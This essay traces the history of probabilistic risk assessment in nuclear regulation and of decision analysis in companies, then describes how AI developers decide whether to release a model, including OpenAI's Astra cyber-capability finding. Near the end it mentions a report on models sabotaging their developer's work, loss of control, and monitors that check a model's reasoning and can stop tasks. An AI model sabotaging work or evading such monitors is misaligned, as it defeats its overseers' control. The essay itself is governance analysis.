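The nuclear industry took up fault trees around the time NASA was dropping them. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had been trying to live down a 1957 report estimating that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people. The commission had polled experts on the chance of such an accident and settled on about 1 in a million per reactor per year, though some of them refused to give a number.

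An update in 1965 raised the estimated worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown. The commission asked a contractor for probabilities to put this in context. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that one method gave a major accident every 500 years of operation, and another gave somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The commission did not publish the update. When a senator asked to see it, the commission refused and promised a new study instead. It agreed to release the update only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

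In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to produce a proper estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. The commissioners hesitated until May 1973, when he gave them a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a meltdown that seriously harmed public health. He based this mostly on judgement, since his team had hardly begun on the fault trees.

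The 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. It found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. It also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than people feared.

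That was a useful finding, but the commission had wanted reassurance. The executive summary of the final report, published in October 1975, compared reactors with air crashes, hurricanes and other familiar dangers. The press release, quoted in a statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Readers could not tell that the figures for familiar dangers came from long records, while those for reactors came from a model of an accident that had never happened.

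After complaints in Congress, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis led the group. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The study gave a margin of a factor of 5 either way, which for 100 reactors means a meltdown every 34 to 850 years. A factor of 50 would mean one every 3 to 8,500 years.

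One calculation particularly annoyed the reviewers, Lewis and colleagues, who wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The study's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected all of them, the chance was 1 in a million. The team had no idea where between these the true figure lay, so it multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

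They nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. The commission accepted their findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable, but it also supported wider use of the method. The newspapers reported only the rejection. One official later recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the regulator's website.

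### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused a relief valve to open, and the valve stuck. Cooling water escaped while the control panel indicated that the valve was shut. The operators misunderstood what was happening and turned off pumps needed for cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

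The 1975 study did not include this sequence. It had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer, and its trees left out the possibility that operators would misread a meter and turn off the pumps. But it had ranked small leaks and human error among the main dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

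The accident supported the study's ranking more than its estimate of the total risk. A month earlier, Hendrie, the regulator's chairman, had told a House subcommittee that commercial reactors had operated safely for about 440 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was under 3%, which is not low enough to rule out bad luck. But the accident does count against Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* study, which argued that the original study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12. Even this defence concluded that the original study's margins of error were too small by a factor of 13.

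Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the regulator was using it in licensing reviews and to set priorities for research and inspection. The 1975 study had identified a total loss of electrical power as a serious danger, but the regulator did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1984, as part of an effort to head off new rules, an industry programme used risk assessment to conclude that severe accidents were extremely unlikely.

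In 1995 the commission adopted a policy that its staff should use the method more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and the state of the art allowed. The method was to complement the older approach, which requires designers to show that a plant can survive a fixed list of accidents and has several independent layers of protection.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had power over every nuclear plant, so it could require risk assessments, which nobody had done for Apollo. Before 1979 it wanted a number that would persuade the public that reactors were safe, which gave critics a reason to attack the number. After that, it no longer needed the assessments to prove anything. Inspectors used them to choose which valves to check, and for that purpose the total risk estimate did not have to persuade anyone.

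### Asking the experts

NUREG-1150, the regulator's December 1990 study of five plants, required probabilities for events that had never occurred. Nobody knew, for example, at what pressure a particular containment building would burst. The 1975 team had faced the same problem and used its own engineering judgement. Lewis and colleagues had accepted this in principle, noting that racing odds are also opinions and match race results remarkably well. They were more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

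An early draft of NUREG-1150 was criticized for collecting expert opinions informally, so the NRC used a formal process to elicit probabilities for the second draft. It assembled panels of specialists, trained them in stating probabilities, and gave them time to prepare their own analyses. The specialists explained their reasoning to one another, and interviewers then questioned each of them separately. According to NRC staff, an outside committee reviewed this draft. The committee's chair, Herbert Kouts, had served on the Lewis review.

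GSK's panels try to agree on a single distribution. The NUREG-1150 analysts instead averaged the experts' distributions with equal weight, so disagreement widened the final margins of error. This is more honest than taking the square root of the product of two guesses, but it gives the most worried expert great influence. If four experts put a probability at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 500. Multiplying the five answers and taking the fifth root would give about 1 in 25,000. Neither rule is obviously correct, and accidents are too rare to show which expert was right.

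The results were similar to those of 1975, though the plants appeared somewhat safer. Bartel attributes the growing accuracy of such studies to decades of operating data. Those data help most with pumps and valves, and much less with the questions the experts had to answer.

### Why the rankings were more use than the total

On the day the commission withdrew its support for the 1975 study's estimate of total risk, its secretary sent the staff rules for using the rest of the study. Under *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979), the staff could compare accident sequences and alternative designs, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities or estimate a system's absolute chance of failure without adequate data.

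The leaking reactor shows why this makes sense. A third independent pump would cut the chance of a meltdown by about 9%, while training that halved the operators' mistakes would cut it by about 45%. If leaks are really ten times as common as the analyst assumed, every path to a meltdown becomes ten times as likely, but training still cuts the risk more, because an error that affects every path equally doesn't change the ranking.

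The regulator can also use the model to judge how serious a fault was. Union of Concerned Scientists staff give the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time. In the leaking reactor, a broken pump makes a meltdown ten times as likely until someone notices, which is a good reason to inspect pumps often.

Rankings can still be wrong. If the two pumps share a mechanic, the pump path becomes as likely as the operator path, and better maintenance may be worth as much as better training. Rankings are also incomplete. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths to failure and that no analysis can include them all. Some members of the group thought the missing paths would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, but one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system that complex.

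There were grounds for the doubt. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It disabled equipment that was supposed to fail independently, and the study's team had to estimate the danger from such a fire in an appendix. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had dismissed some causes of accidents too easily, including fires, earthquakes and human error. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the emergency power at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique from about 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the industry's assessments still assumed workers made fewer mistakes than plants recorded.

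Fixing the weakest point first is worthwhile even when the list of weak points is incomplete. But the decision to license a reactor or launch a Shuttle depends on the total risk. The decision to release an AI model would too, and some researchers now propose the same method for it. The American nuclear regulator has never relied on the total alone for its decisions about reactors. It requires plants to have independent barriers, however small a risk the owner calculates.

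## Why did companies that adopted decision analysis let it lapse?

In most companies, decision analysis lasts only as long as somebody there wants it, because no regulator can require a film manufacturer, for example, to use decision trees in the way the American nuclear regulator can require plants to assess their risks.

Decision analysis looked secure in 1982, when Jacob Ulvila and Rex Brown, who both sold it, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that major corporations used it as routinely as market research or cost analysis. Six years later Ronald Howard, who had named the field, wrote in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988) that it had "not become commonplace even in very important decisions". Howard's account is more credible because he had no reason to play down his own subject. He also thought the method was about to break through, partly because of spreadsheets and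 better software.

### What stalled

Cabantous and Gond compiled counts of articles on decision analysis in the main management science journals. The number rose from 1955 to about 1985 and then fell. They also interviewed 32 people active in the field, many of whom had expected it to have more effect on how companies make decisions. Cabantous and Gond call decision analysis a "half-success".

Article counts are only a rough measure of how much companies use decision analysis. Analysts can publish articles about a method while it is new, but a company that uses it every week has nothing new to report. The counts also fell partly because analysts who work on drugs or weapons now tend to publish in medical and military journals. Between 1990 and 2001, *Interfaces*, a journal for practitioners, published 40 articles on applications of the method, while the more academic *Management Science*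 published four.

The interviews have a different weakness. Only three of the 32 people interviewed were then working for a company that used decision analysis (Baxter, Boeing and Chevron). Most of the others taught it, sold it or wrote software for it. They knew how clients had received it, but executives who had stopped paying for it would have known more about why companies dropped it.

In 2004 Ralph Keeney, one of the 32, had roughly estimated that of every 10,000 decisions, 1,000 deserve careful thought, but only 40 get any systematic thought and only 10 of those get a quantitative analysis. Of those 1,000, he would have given 50 a full decision analysis, 200 a partial one, and the other 750 only clear thinking in the spirit of the method. These are guesses, but they show that even a leading advocate wanted a full analysis for only one decision in 200.

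Decision analysis stayed in use in a few industries, mainly oil, pharmaceuticals and defence, but did not become the usual way to make big decisions anywhere else.

### DuPont

The chemical company DuPont encountered decision analysis early. In 1962, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard were working with its executives, trying to turn their judgements into probabilities. A 1971 company handbook directed staff to use Monte Carlo simulation to find the range of possible values for a new venture. It also recommended tornado charts, which show how far each uncertain quantity could change the result, with the longest bar at the top.

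Most of the growth in use came after 1986, so the instructions had been in the company's handbook for about 15 years before many people followed them. Use grew when the organisation changed. *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont* (Krumm and Rolle, 1992) describes how the company combined its own staff with outside help and built the analysis into several regular business processes. One business used it to find a strategy valued at $175m more. Like SmithKline Beecham's $2.6bn, this was an increase in estimated value, and it came from a single business that the company chose to write about.

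DuPont's programme is much harder to follow after 1992. Companies write up programmes that are going well and seldom the ones they close, so the published record rarely shows how programmes ended. DuPont merged with Dow in 2017 and the combined company split into three in 2019, so anything left of the programme by then was no longer in the company it was designed for.

### Kodak

Eastman Kodak kept better records. Clemen and Kwit (2001) used them in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. Clemen deserves credit for asking whether the method works, since he had warned in 1999 that the question was risky. Most companies can't answer it, he and Kwit explain, because each analysis is a one-off and nobody tracks what it was worth.

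The billion dollars is still an estimate, because it depends on a judgment about what the company would have done without the analyses, which nobody can observe. Even if the figure is right, $100m a year was less than 1% of Kodak's sales, which were about $14bn in 1999. That was a good return on a small team of analysts, but much too little to save a company whose main product was about to become obsolete.

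Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. A month later James Matheson, who had led the Stanford Research Institute's decision analysts, blamed managers who were used to a stable business and unwilling to embrace uncertainty. His article in his firm's newsletter, *Kodak joins the pantheon of “Brain Dead” companies* (Matheson 2012), doesn't mention that Kodak had employed decision analysts for at least ten years.

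Matheson sells software for analysing uncertainty, and he chose his examples after they had failed, leaving out companies that ignored uncertainty and did well. His list of other fallen companies includes Westinghouse, whose lift managers had taken part in what became the first decision conference. Kodak did try to change. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) describes its repeated attempts at renewal, all of which failed.

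Decision analysis could have been worth a billion dollars to Kodak without preventing its bankruptcy. A company can analyse a hundred projects well and never have its analysts study its largest question, which for Kodak was how fast film would decline. It can also analyse that question well and still fail. Kodak's history doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that a record of useful analyses is not enough to protect a company.

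### Prediction markets at Google and elsewhere

Some companies tried to get probabilities more cheaply by running internal prediction markets on questions such as whether a product would launch on time. The markets predicted well. Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran some at Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, and in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002) they report that the markets beat the company's official sales forecast in six of eight cases. At Siemens in Austria, a market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools still showed it on time.

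The best evidence is *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, 2015), which covers Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials. The markets improved on the experts' forecasts at all three companies, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%, even though few people traded, the prizes were small, and some traders worked on the projects being forecast. Prices at Google were somewhat too optimistic, but the bias shrank as traders gained experience.

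Google's first prediction market opened in 2005 and had lapsed by the early 2010s. Cowgill, who had started it as an employee, had by then left to do a doctorate. Other employees started a new one in 2020. This suggests that the market depended on a few enthusiasts. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted such markets for decades, argues that they deprive managers of an excuse. When a project fails, its managers like to say that nobody could have seen it coming, which is hard to claim if a market price had been falling for months. Hanson's theory fits the Siemens case, but he is an advocate explaining why his own idea failed to spread. Inaccuracy was not the reason managers dropped these markets.

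### What oil and gas staff say

To find out why companies don't use decision analysis more, Newman, Begg and Welsh (2018) interviewed 34 senior oil and gas staff, mostly in Australia, with an average of 29 years in the industry. They then ran an online survey, in which 94% of the 78 respondents agreed at least slightly that companies should use decision analysis for major project decisions. Only 50% agreed that companies did, and 36% disagreed.

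This 44-point gap is the study's best-known result, but it is less reliable than it looks. The survey did not define decision analysis, and the researchers admit that some people may have taken the words in their everyday sense, agreeing only that companies should analyse their major decisions and not that they should use methods such as decision trees. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and about two-thirds of the participants worked for two companies. About half of the interviewees probably answered the survey as well. No decision analyst took part in the survey.

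Newman and colleagues tested six possible reasons for the gap and accepted three.

| Proposed reason | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People don't understand the method well | Interviewees' explanations of it | Supported |
| People rely mainly on experience and judgement | 55% agreed, 31% disagreed | Supported |
| Projects are driven by their schedules | 97% agreed | Supported |
| People think the method is complicated | 32% agreed, 51% disagreed | Not supported |
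| Teams don't know what the decision-maker wants | 92% said they spend time finding out | Not supported |
| Teams don't check early what the decision needs | 57% said they do check | Not supported |

The last two rows show people judging their own conduct, and people tend to judge themselves favorably. In the survey, for example, 84% of participants said they regularly checked the quality of a decision before making it. Decision analysts use a checklist of six elements of a good decision, such as a suitable range of options and reliable information. Of the 34 interviewees, 19 said they knew the checklist. They could name 2.4 of the six elements on average, and nobody could name all six.

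### Ten explanations, in order

Practitioners and researchers have offered at least ten explanations for why companies let decision analysis lapse. The table ranks them by how much they seem to explain, so some with less data behind them rank above others with more.

| Explanation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Companies absorbed the method into spreadsheets and stage gates | Surveys of use and the Norwegian forecasts |
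| 2. Project teams used it to argue for their projects | Biased forecasts, which also fit honest error, and testimony |
| 3. It depended on consultants or one sponsor | Company histories and testimony |
| 4. Few people could show that it paid | Very few attempts to measure the benefit |
| 5. It threatened executives' discretion | Testimony |
| 6. Managers feared a written number | Testimony and the conduct of public agencies |
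| 7. People trusted their experience | A survey, with a borderline result |
| 8. People did not understand it | Interviews |
| 9. Schedules left no time | A survey that can't separate users from non-users |
| 10. The profession was too doctrinaire | Testimony, and the timing is wrong |

### How the method turned into paperwork

Some of the decline is only apparent. By the late 1990s, most of the oil companies in Macmillan's study routinely used decision trees and no longer needed consultants to do so. SmartOrg, Matheson's firm, reports that some clients built their own teams, while others reused software that consultants had written for earlier problems. Analysts had also designed their tools to hide the theory. One analyst told Cabantous and Gond that managers would happily draw a decision tree but would "go nuts" if he asked for their utility function.

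Companies can keep the procedures of decision analysis after losing the reasoning behind them, as many did with stage gates. At each gate, managers are supposed to ask whether they know enough to decide and, if so, whether they want to go on. The team should do only the work that could change the answer. Walkup and Ligon (2006), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of the Stage-Gate...*, found that most companies had replaced this approach with a list of activities to complete. A team working from a list may order a seismic survey even when no result could change the decision to drill.

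Norway's production forecasts, with their uninformative ranges, are the best evidence that this happened. On paper, every company that submitted them used probabilities.

When a project needs a number to pass an approval gate, its team has a reason to produce a favorable one. In a proper decision analysis, the team gives decision-makers an honest account of several options and lets them choose. Walkup and Ligon describe teams that instead pick an option themselves and promote it, because the company rewards them for getting projects approved, usually as fast as possible. They consider this one of the main ways oil and gas projects go wrong.

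This is only the judgement of two experienced observers, but advocacy, unlike the other theories, explains why a sensible executive might stop reading the analysis. It is reasonable to ignore probabilities that come from people who want the project approved. SmithKline Beecham responded by having an independent team value every project, which a company has to keep paying for after the first impressive result.

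### Dependence on outsiders

Consultants brought the method into most companies and left when the job was done. Cabantous and Gond suggest that short assignments rarely make the method a habit. Lawrence Phillips's account of his own career gives several examples. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* he describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a customer. The board had turned down a safer design eleven times in eleven months. Phillips drew a decision tree with 50 paths. Three directors disputed some of the figures, but the old product came out ahead only if all three were right, and no director believed that. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

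The method worked about as well as it could have, but this was a single decision made with an outsider's help, and Phillips doesn't report that the company ever used a decision tree again. He also helped the head of ICL, then Britain's largest computer company, think about how to spend £200m, and writes that he still doesn't know what the man decided.

Another company had paid a consultancy to interview its managers, build a model elsewhere and return with slides recommending the best course. The company told Phillips that the consultants had missed the real problem. Phillips brought the managers together to build a model themselves, and they chose to refurbish an old factory instead of building a new one. He concludes that an analyst should never tell clients what to do. His evidence of the rival's failure comes from the client who then hired him, so the case is not a fair comparison of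 the two approaches.

By 2005, Rex Brown was also less optimistic about decision analysis than he had been in 1982. In *The Operation Was a Success but the Patient Died*, published that year, he argued that decision aids often fail because analysts follow their own priorities instead of the decision-maker's needs.

Chevron is a counterexample. When Cabantous and Gond did their interviews, it employed a decision analysis practice leader. DuPont's use of the method also grew when the company organised its own people to do the work. These are only two companies, but they suggest that the method lasts longer where it is somebody's permanent job.

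### Too little proof

Managers might have kept using decision analysis if they had seen that it was profitable, but few analysts tried to show them. As late as 2018, Newman and colleagues were calling for convincing evidence that better decisions lead to more successful projects. Analysts usually report the rise in expected value that their own model calculated. The SmithKline Beecham figure is of this kind, as is the $1.37bn that Phillips reports for a drug company that reallocated its spending among 12 projects.

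Lack of proof is a weaker explanation because some programmes ended despite evidence that they worked. Google let its prediction market lapse even though it had evidence that the market was accurate. The American intelligence agencies closed a prediction market that had been more accurate than their own reports. Kodak's case is less clear, since the company's troubles may have ended its programme regardless of what anyone thought of it. A programme still needs a sponsor, though proof may help that sponsor defend its budget.

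### Executives and numbers

The two explanations that practitioners like best are also the hardest to test. According to Matheson, senior managers in successful companies come to believe that they are anointed to "call the shots". A method that openly sets out the options and their values would leave such managers with less to decide. Howard suggested something similar in 1988, writing that human nature might set the final limit on the method's use.

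A more charitable explanation is that an executive may know things the model leaves out, such as a merger under discussion, and may not be free to explain them. Newman and colleagues raise this possibility. Indifference, rather than fear, can also be the reason. In Israel in 1975, Kahneman found that officials who had asked for the analysis were simply not interested in its numbers.

Fear of putting a risk estimate in writing is easier to document in public bodies than in companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission withheld its 1965 estimate of the worst reactor accident for eight years. Companies have similar reasons for caution, because a file that records a 10% chance that a product will injure people could be used against them in court. But the only evidence that companies avoid decision analysis for this reason is what people like Hanson say, and companies in dangerous industries, such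 as oil and drugs, have been among its heaviest users.

### What the survey can and can't explain

Data support all three reasons that Newman and colleagues accepted, but each is weaker as a cause than it first appears.

Of the 78 people, 43 (55%) agreed that they relied mainly on experience and judgement. This is significantly more than the 43% the researchers would have expected if everyone had picked one of the seven possible answers at random, three of which counted as agreement. A more natural test is whether most people rely on experience, and the result does not clearly show this. If opinion were evenly split, a majority at least this large would still turn up about one time in five. The same people rejected, by 96% to 1%, the idea that experienced staff can skip the check on a decision's quality.

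A better argument that experience is a poor guide here comes from Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition. They agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the expert has met many similar situations, has had quick, reliable feedback, and is not swayed by emotion or personal interest. Klein had studied fire commanders, one of whom insisted that he never made decisions because the right action was usually obvious. An oil executive deciding whether to develop a field may feel just as sure, but has seen few fields like it, waits years for the result and often has a stake in the answer.

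The interviews show that people understand the method poorly. Only 55% of those asked had ever carried out a decision analysis, and the researchers rated their understanding lower than the interviewees did. But people rarely learn a method that their company doesn't use, so their poor understanding may be as much a result of the lapse as a cause.

Even experts make mistakes in decision analysis. In Phillips's example, the new product was worth £81.6m on average and the old one £77.2m, and the new one would be worth £88.8m if its launch went smoothly. The managing director asked whether he could justify spending up to £11.6m, the difference between £88.8m and £77.2m, to ensure a smooth launch, and Phillips said yes. The correct limit was £7.2m, because the company could already expect £81.6m from the new product without the extra spending. The mistake did no harm, because the director thought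 he could ensure a smooth launch for less than half of £11.6m, which was below the correct limit.

Almost everyone, 97%, agreed that schedules often drive projects. But if nearly all projects are rushed, time pressure can't explain why some companies use decision analysis and others don't. The method also takes little time compared with the years the industry spends getting from exploration to a commitment to develop a field. The main deterrent is that an analysis might send a project back a stage, which a team with a deadline would rather avoid. That makes schedule pressure a form of the advocacy problem. Newman and colleagues cite research showing that projects driven by their schedules tend to finish later and cost more.

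### Heathens, heretics and cults

The profession may be partly to blame. In 1992 Howard sorted rival approaches into heathens, who started from a different philosophy; heretics, who wanted to change the rules to match how people behave in experiments; and cults, which followed the procedure but bent the rules whenever logic gave an unwelcome answer. He called his own approach the "old-time religion". Cabantous and Gond think this strictness limited the field by turning away potential allies. Some practitioners also felt out of place, and in the mid-1990s they set up their own group, which academics and consultants could attend only by invitation.

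This was probably not a main cause, because the number of articles on decision analysis had been declining for several years before Howard wrote, and few managers are likely to have followed the quarrel. The explanation has some support, though, because looser versions of the method do spread faster. In the Marine Corps, a version with no probabilities spread within a couple of years.

Howard had a point about the cults, though. He described them as people who avoid the dictates of logic "while appearing to have done a Decision Analysis". Some of Norway's oil companies may have done the same.

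## How do AI developers decide now whether to release a model?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the procedure it follows before it releases a model. The procedure resembles a drug company's stage gates, with tests of dangerous abilities in place of clinical trials, and contains no decision tree. OpenAI names the abilities that worry it in advance, tests each new model for them, and requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

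Anthropic and Google DeepMind make release decisions in a broadly similar way to OpenAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that all three companies had set conditions for halting development or release if their safeguards fell short. All three also planned to test models during training and both before and after release. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework and has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called critical capability levels.

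OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to trace from written rules to a real decision, because the company described in August and September 2026 how it applied its rules to a model called Astra.

### From threat scenario to release

The process starts with threat scenarios. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company looks for measurable abilities that could plausibly lead to such harm and that add a danger existing tools did not already pose. It tracks three areas and describes two thresholds in each.

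| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
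| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Most of these would fail the clairvoyance test. Someone who knew the future would still have to ask how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be. The last entry comes closest to passing, since OpenAI requires the faster pace to last several months and gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation of progress.

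Next, OpenAI tests the model, starting with automated tests. For each one, it sets a score in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Those scores would pass the clairvoyance test, but they are only proxies for the danger. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, with the best tools available, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even that result as a minimum, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release.

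The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more evidence, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of the release.

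The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Company leaders appoint the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The group reports on one model at a time, whereas SmithKline Beecham's internal analysts gave managers four versions of every project to compare.

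OpenAI's procedure also leaves out the benefits of a release. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Executives presumably think about revenue, competitors and the good a model could do, but they don't have to write any of that down. A rule like this can be sensible, and nuclear regulators use some similar ones, but it needs a definition of "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in ailabwatch by a critic of the company, calls the framework better than its predecessor but objects that it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards, so it has little force as a commitment.

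OpenAI compares outcomes in one case. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### How far numbers already enter

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new laws. It says that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control over a model. It also says that OpenAI is still working out an approach to a fourth, harmful manipulation of people. The estimates for the first three resemble the first half of a decision analysis.

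But the document contains no probabilities, and neither do OpenAI's posts about Astra. It describes three tiers of capability in words for each of the three risks. The top tier for cyberattacks is nearly identical to the Critical threshold in the older framework. OpenAI says its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company may keep numerical estimates internally, but outsiders can't compare them with what happens later.

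The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The newer one covers any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model could have a 5% chance of contributing to the smaller disaster and a 0.01% chance of contributing to the larger one. Novartis's experts similarly gave the same drug a 4% or a 46% chance of success depending on how the company defined success. A board told only "the probability of severe harm" would not know which definition the figure was based on.

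Anthropic also describes risk mainly in words rather than numbers. Its risk reports explain why it thinks its models are safe enough. In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. One reader might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, the same problem Sherman Kent had with "a serious possibility" in 1951.

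Anthropic's staff surveys come closer to probability elicitation. The company has asked small groups of employees, for the system cards it publishes with new models, whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It has used the answers as evidence on whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. These employees know the work and use the model every day, so they are reasonable experts to ask. They also work for the company that wants to release the model, and a formal interview would begin with questions about that.

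A yes-or-no question also loses information. If every employee thought there was a 30% chance that the model could do the job, and so had crossed the threshold, they would all answer no and the company would report a unanimous result. Asking each person for a probability would take no longer.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not prescribe a way to calculate a probability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the bargain behind the law: the state lets AI companies design their own ways of managing risk, because they have most of the technical expertise, but they must disclose their evidence, and public bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

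The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in the same year, goes a little further. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks from their models. They may express the estimate as a percentage, a score or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility may be why OpenAI describes its tiers in prose even though it says it estimates probabilities.

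In the legal documents, OpenAI makes a useful commitment to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It must also consider, at least every six months, whether to update its report on its most capable models. A decision analyst would want the same record, but with numerical estimates.

Laws also make the frameworks harder to drop. TensorFeed, a website that compared the companies' documents, argues that a developer can edit a voluntary policy the night before a launch, but not one it has published to comply with a statute. It reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025 and that Google DeepMind had none. The protection is only partial, because OpenAI can change its legal document as long as it publishes the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

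### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. As its rules intend, OpenAI would act as if Astra had crossed the Critical threshold unless it could show otherwise.

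In this case, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it had not. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while developing the model that had to meet it. The pause was at most a partial halt, which was less than the plain wording of the rule required.

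OpenAI published the final finding in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used far less computation. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

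Human experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It found new flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that let the attacker run commands on someone's computer when they opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These are impressive results, but they come from a few systems, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it took the cautious view. That seems right, since flaws in a browser and an operating system affect almost everyone. But another company could have decided from the same evidence that two systems were not many.

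In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had identified two ways the model could do serious harm. Criminals could use it to attack critical systems, or the model could do something harmful that nobody had asked for. To reduce criminal misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and put stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. To guard against harmful actions nobody requested, it added monitors that check the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically.

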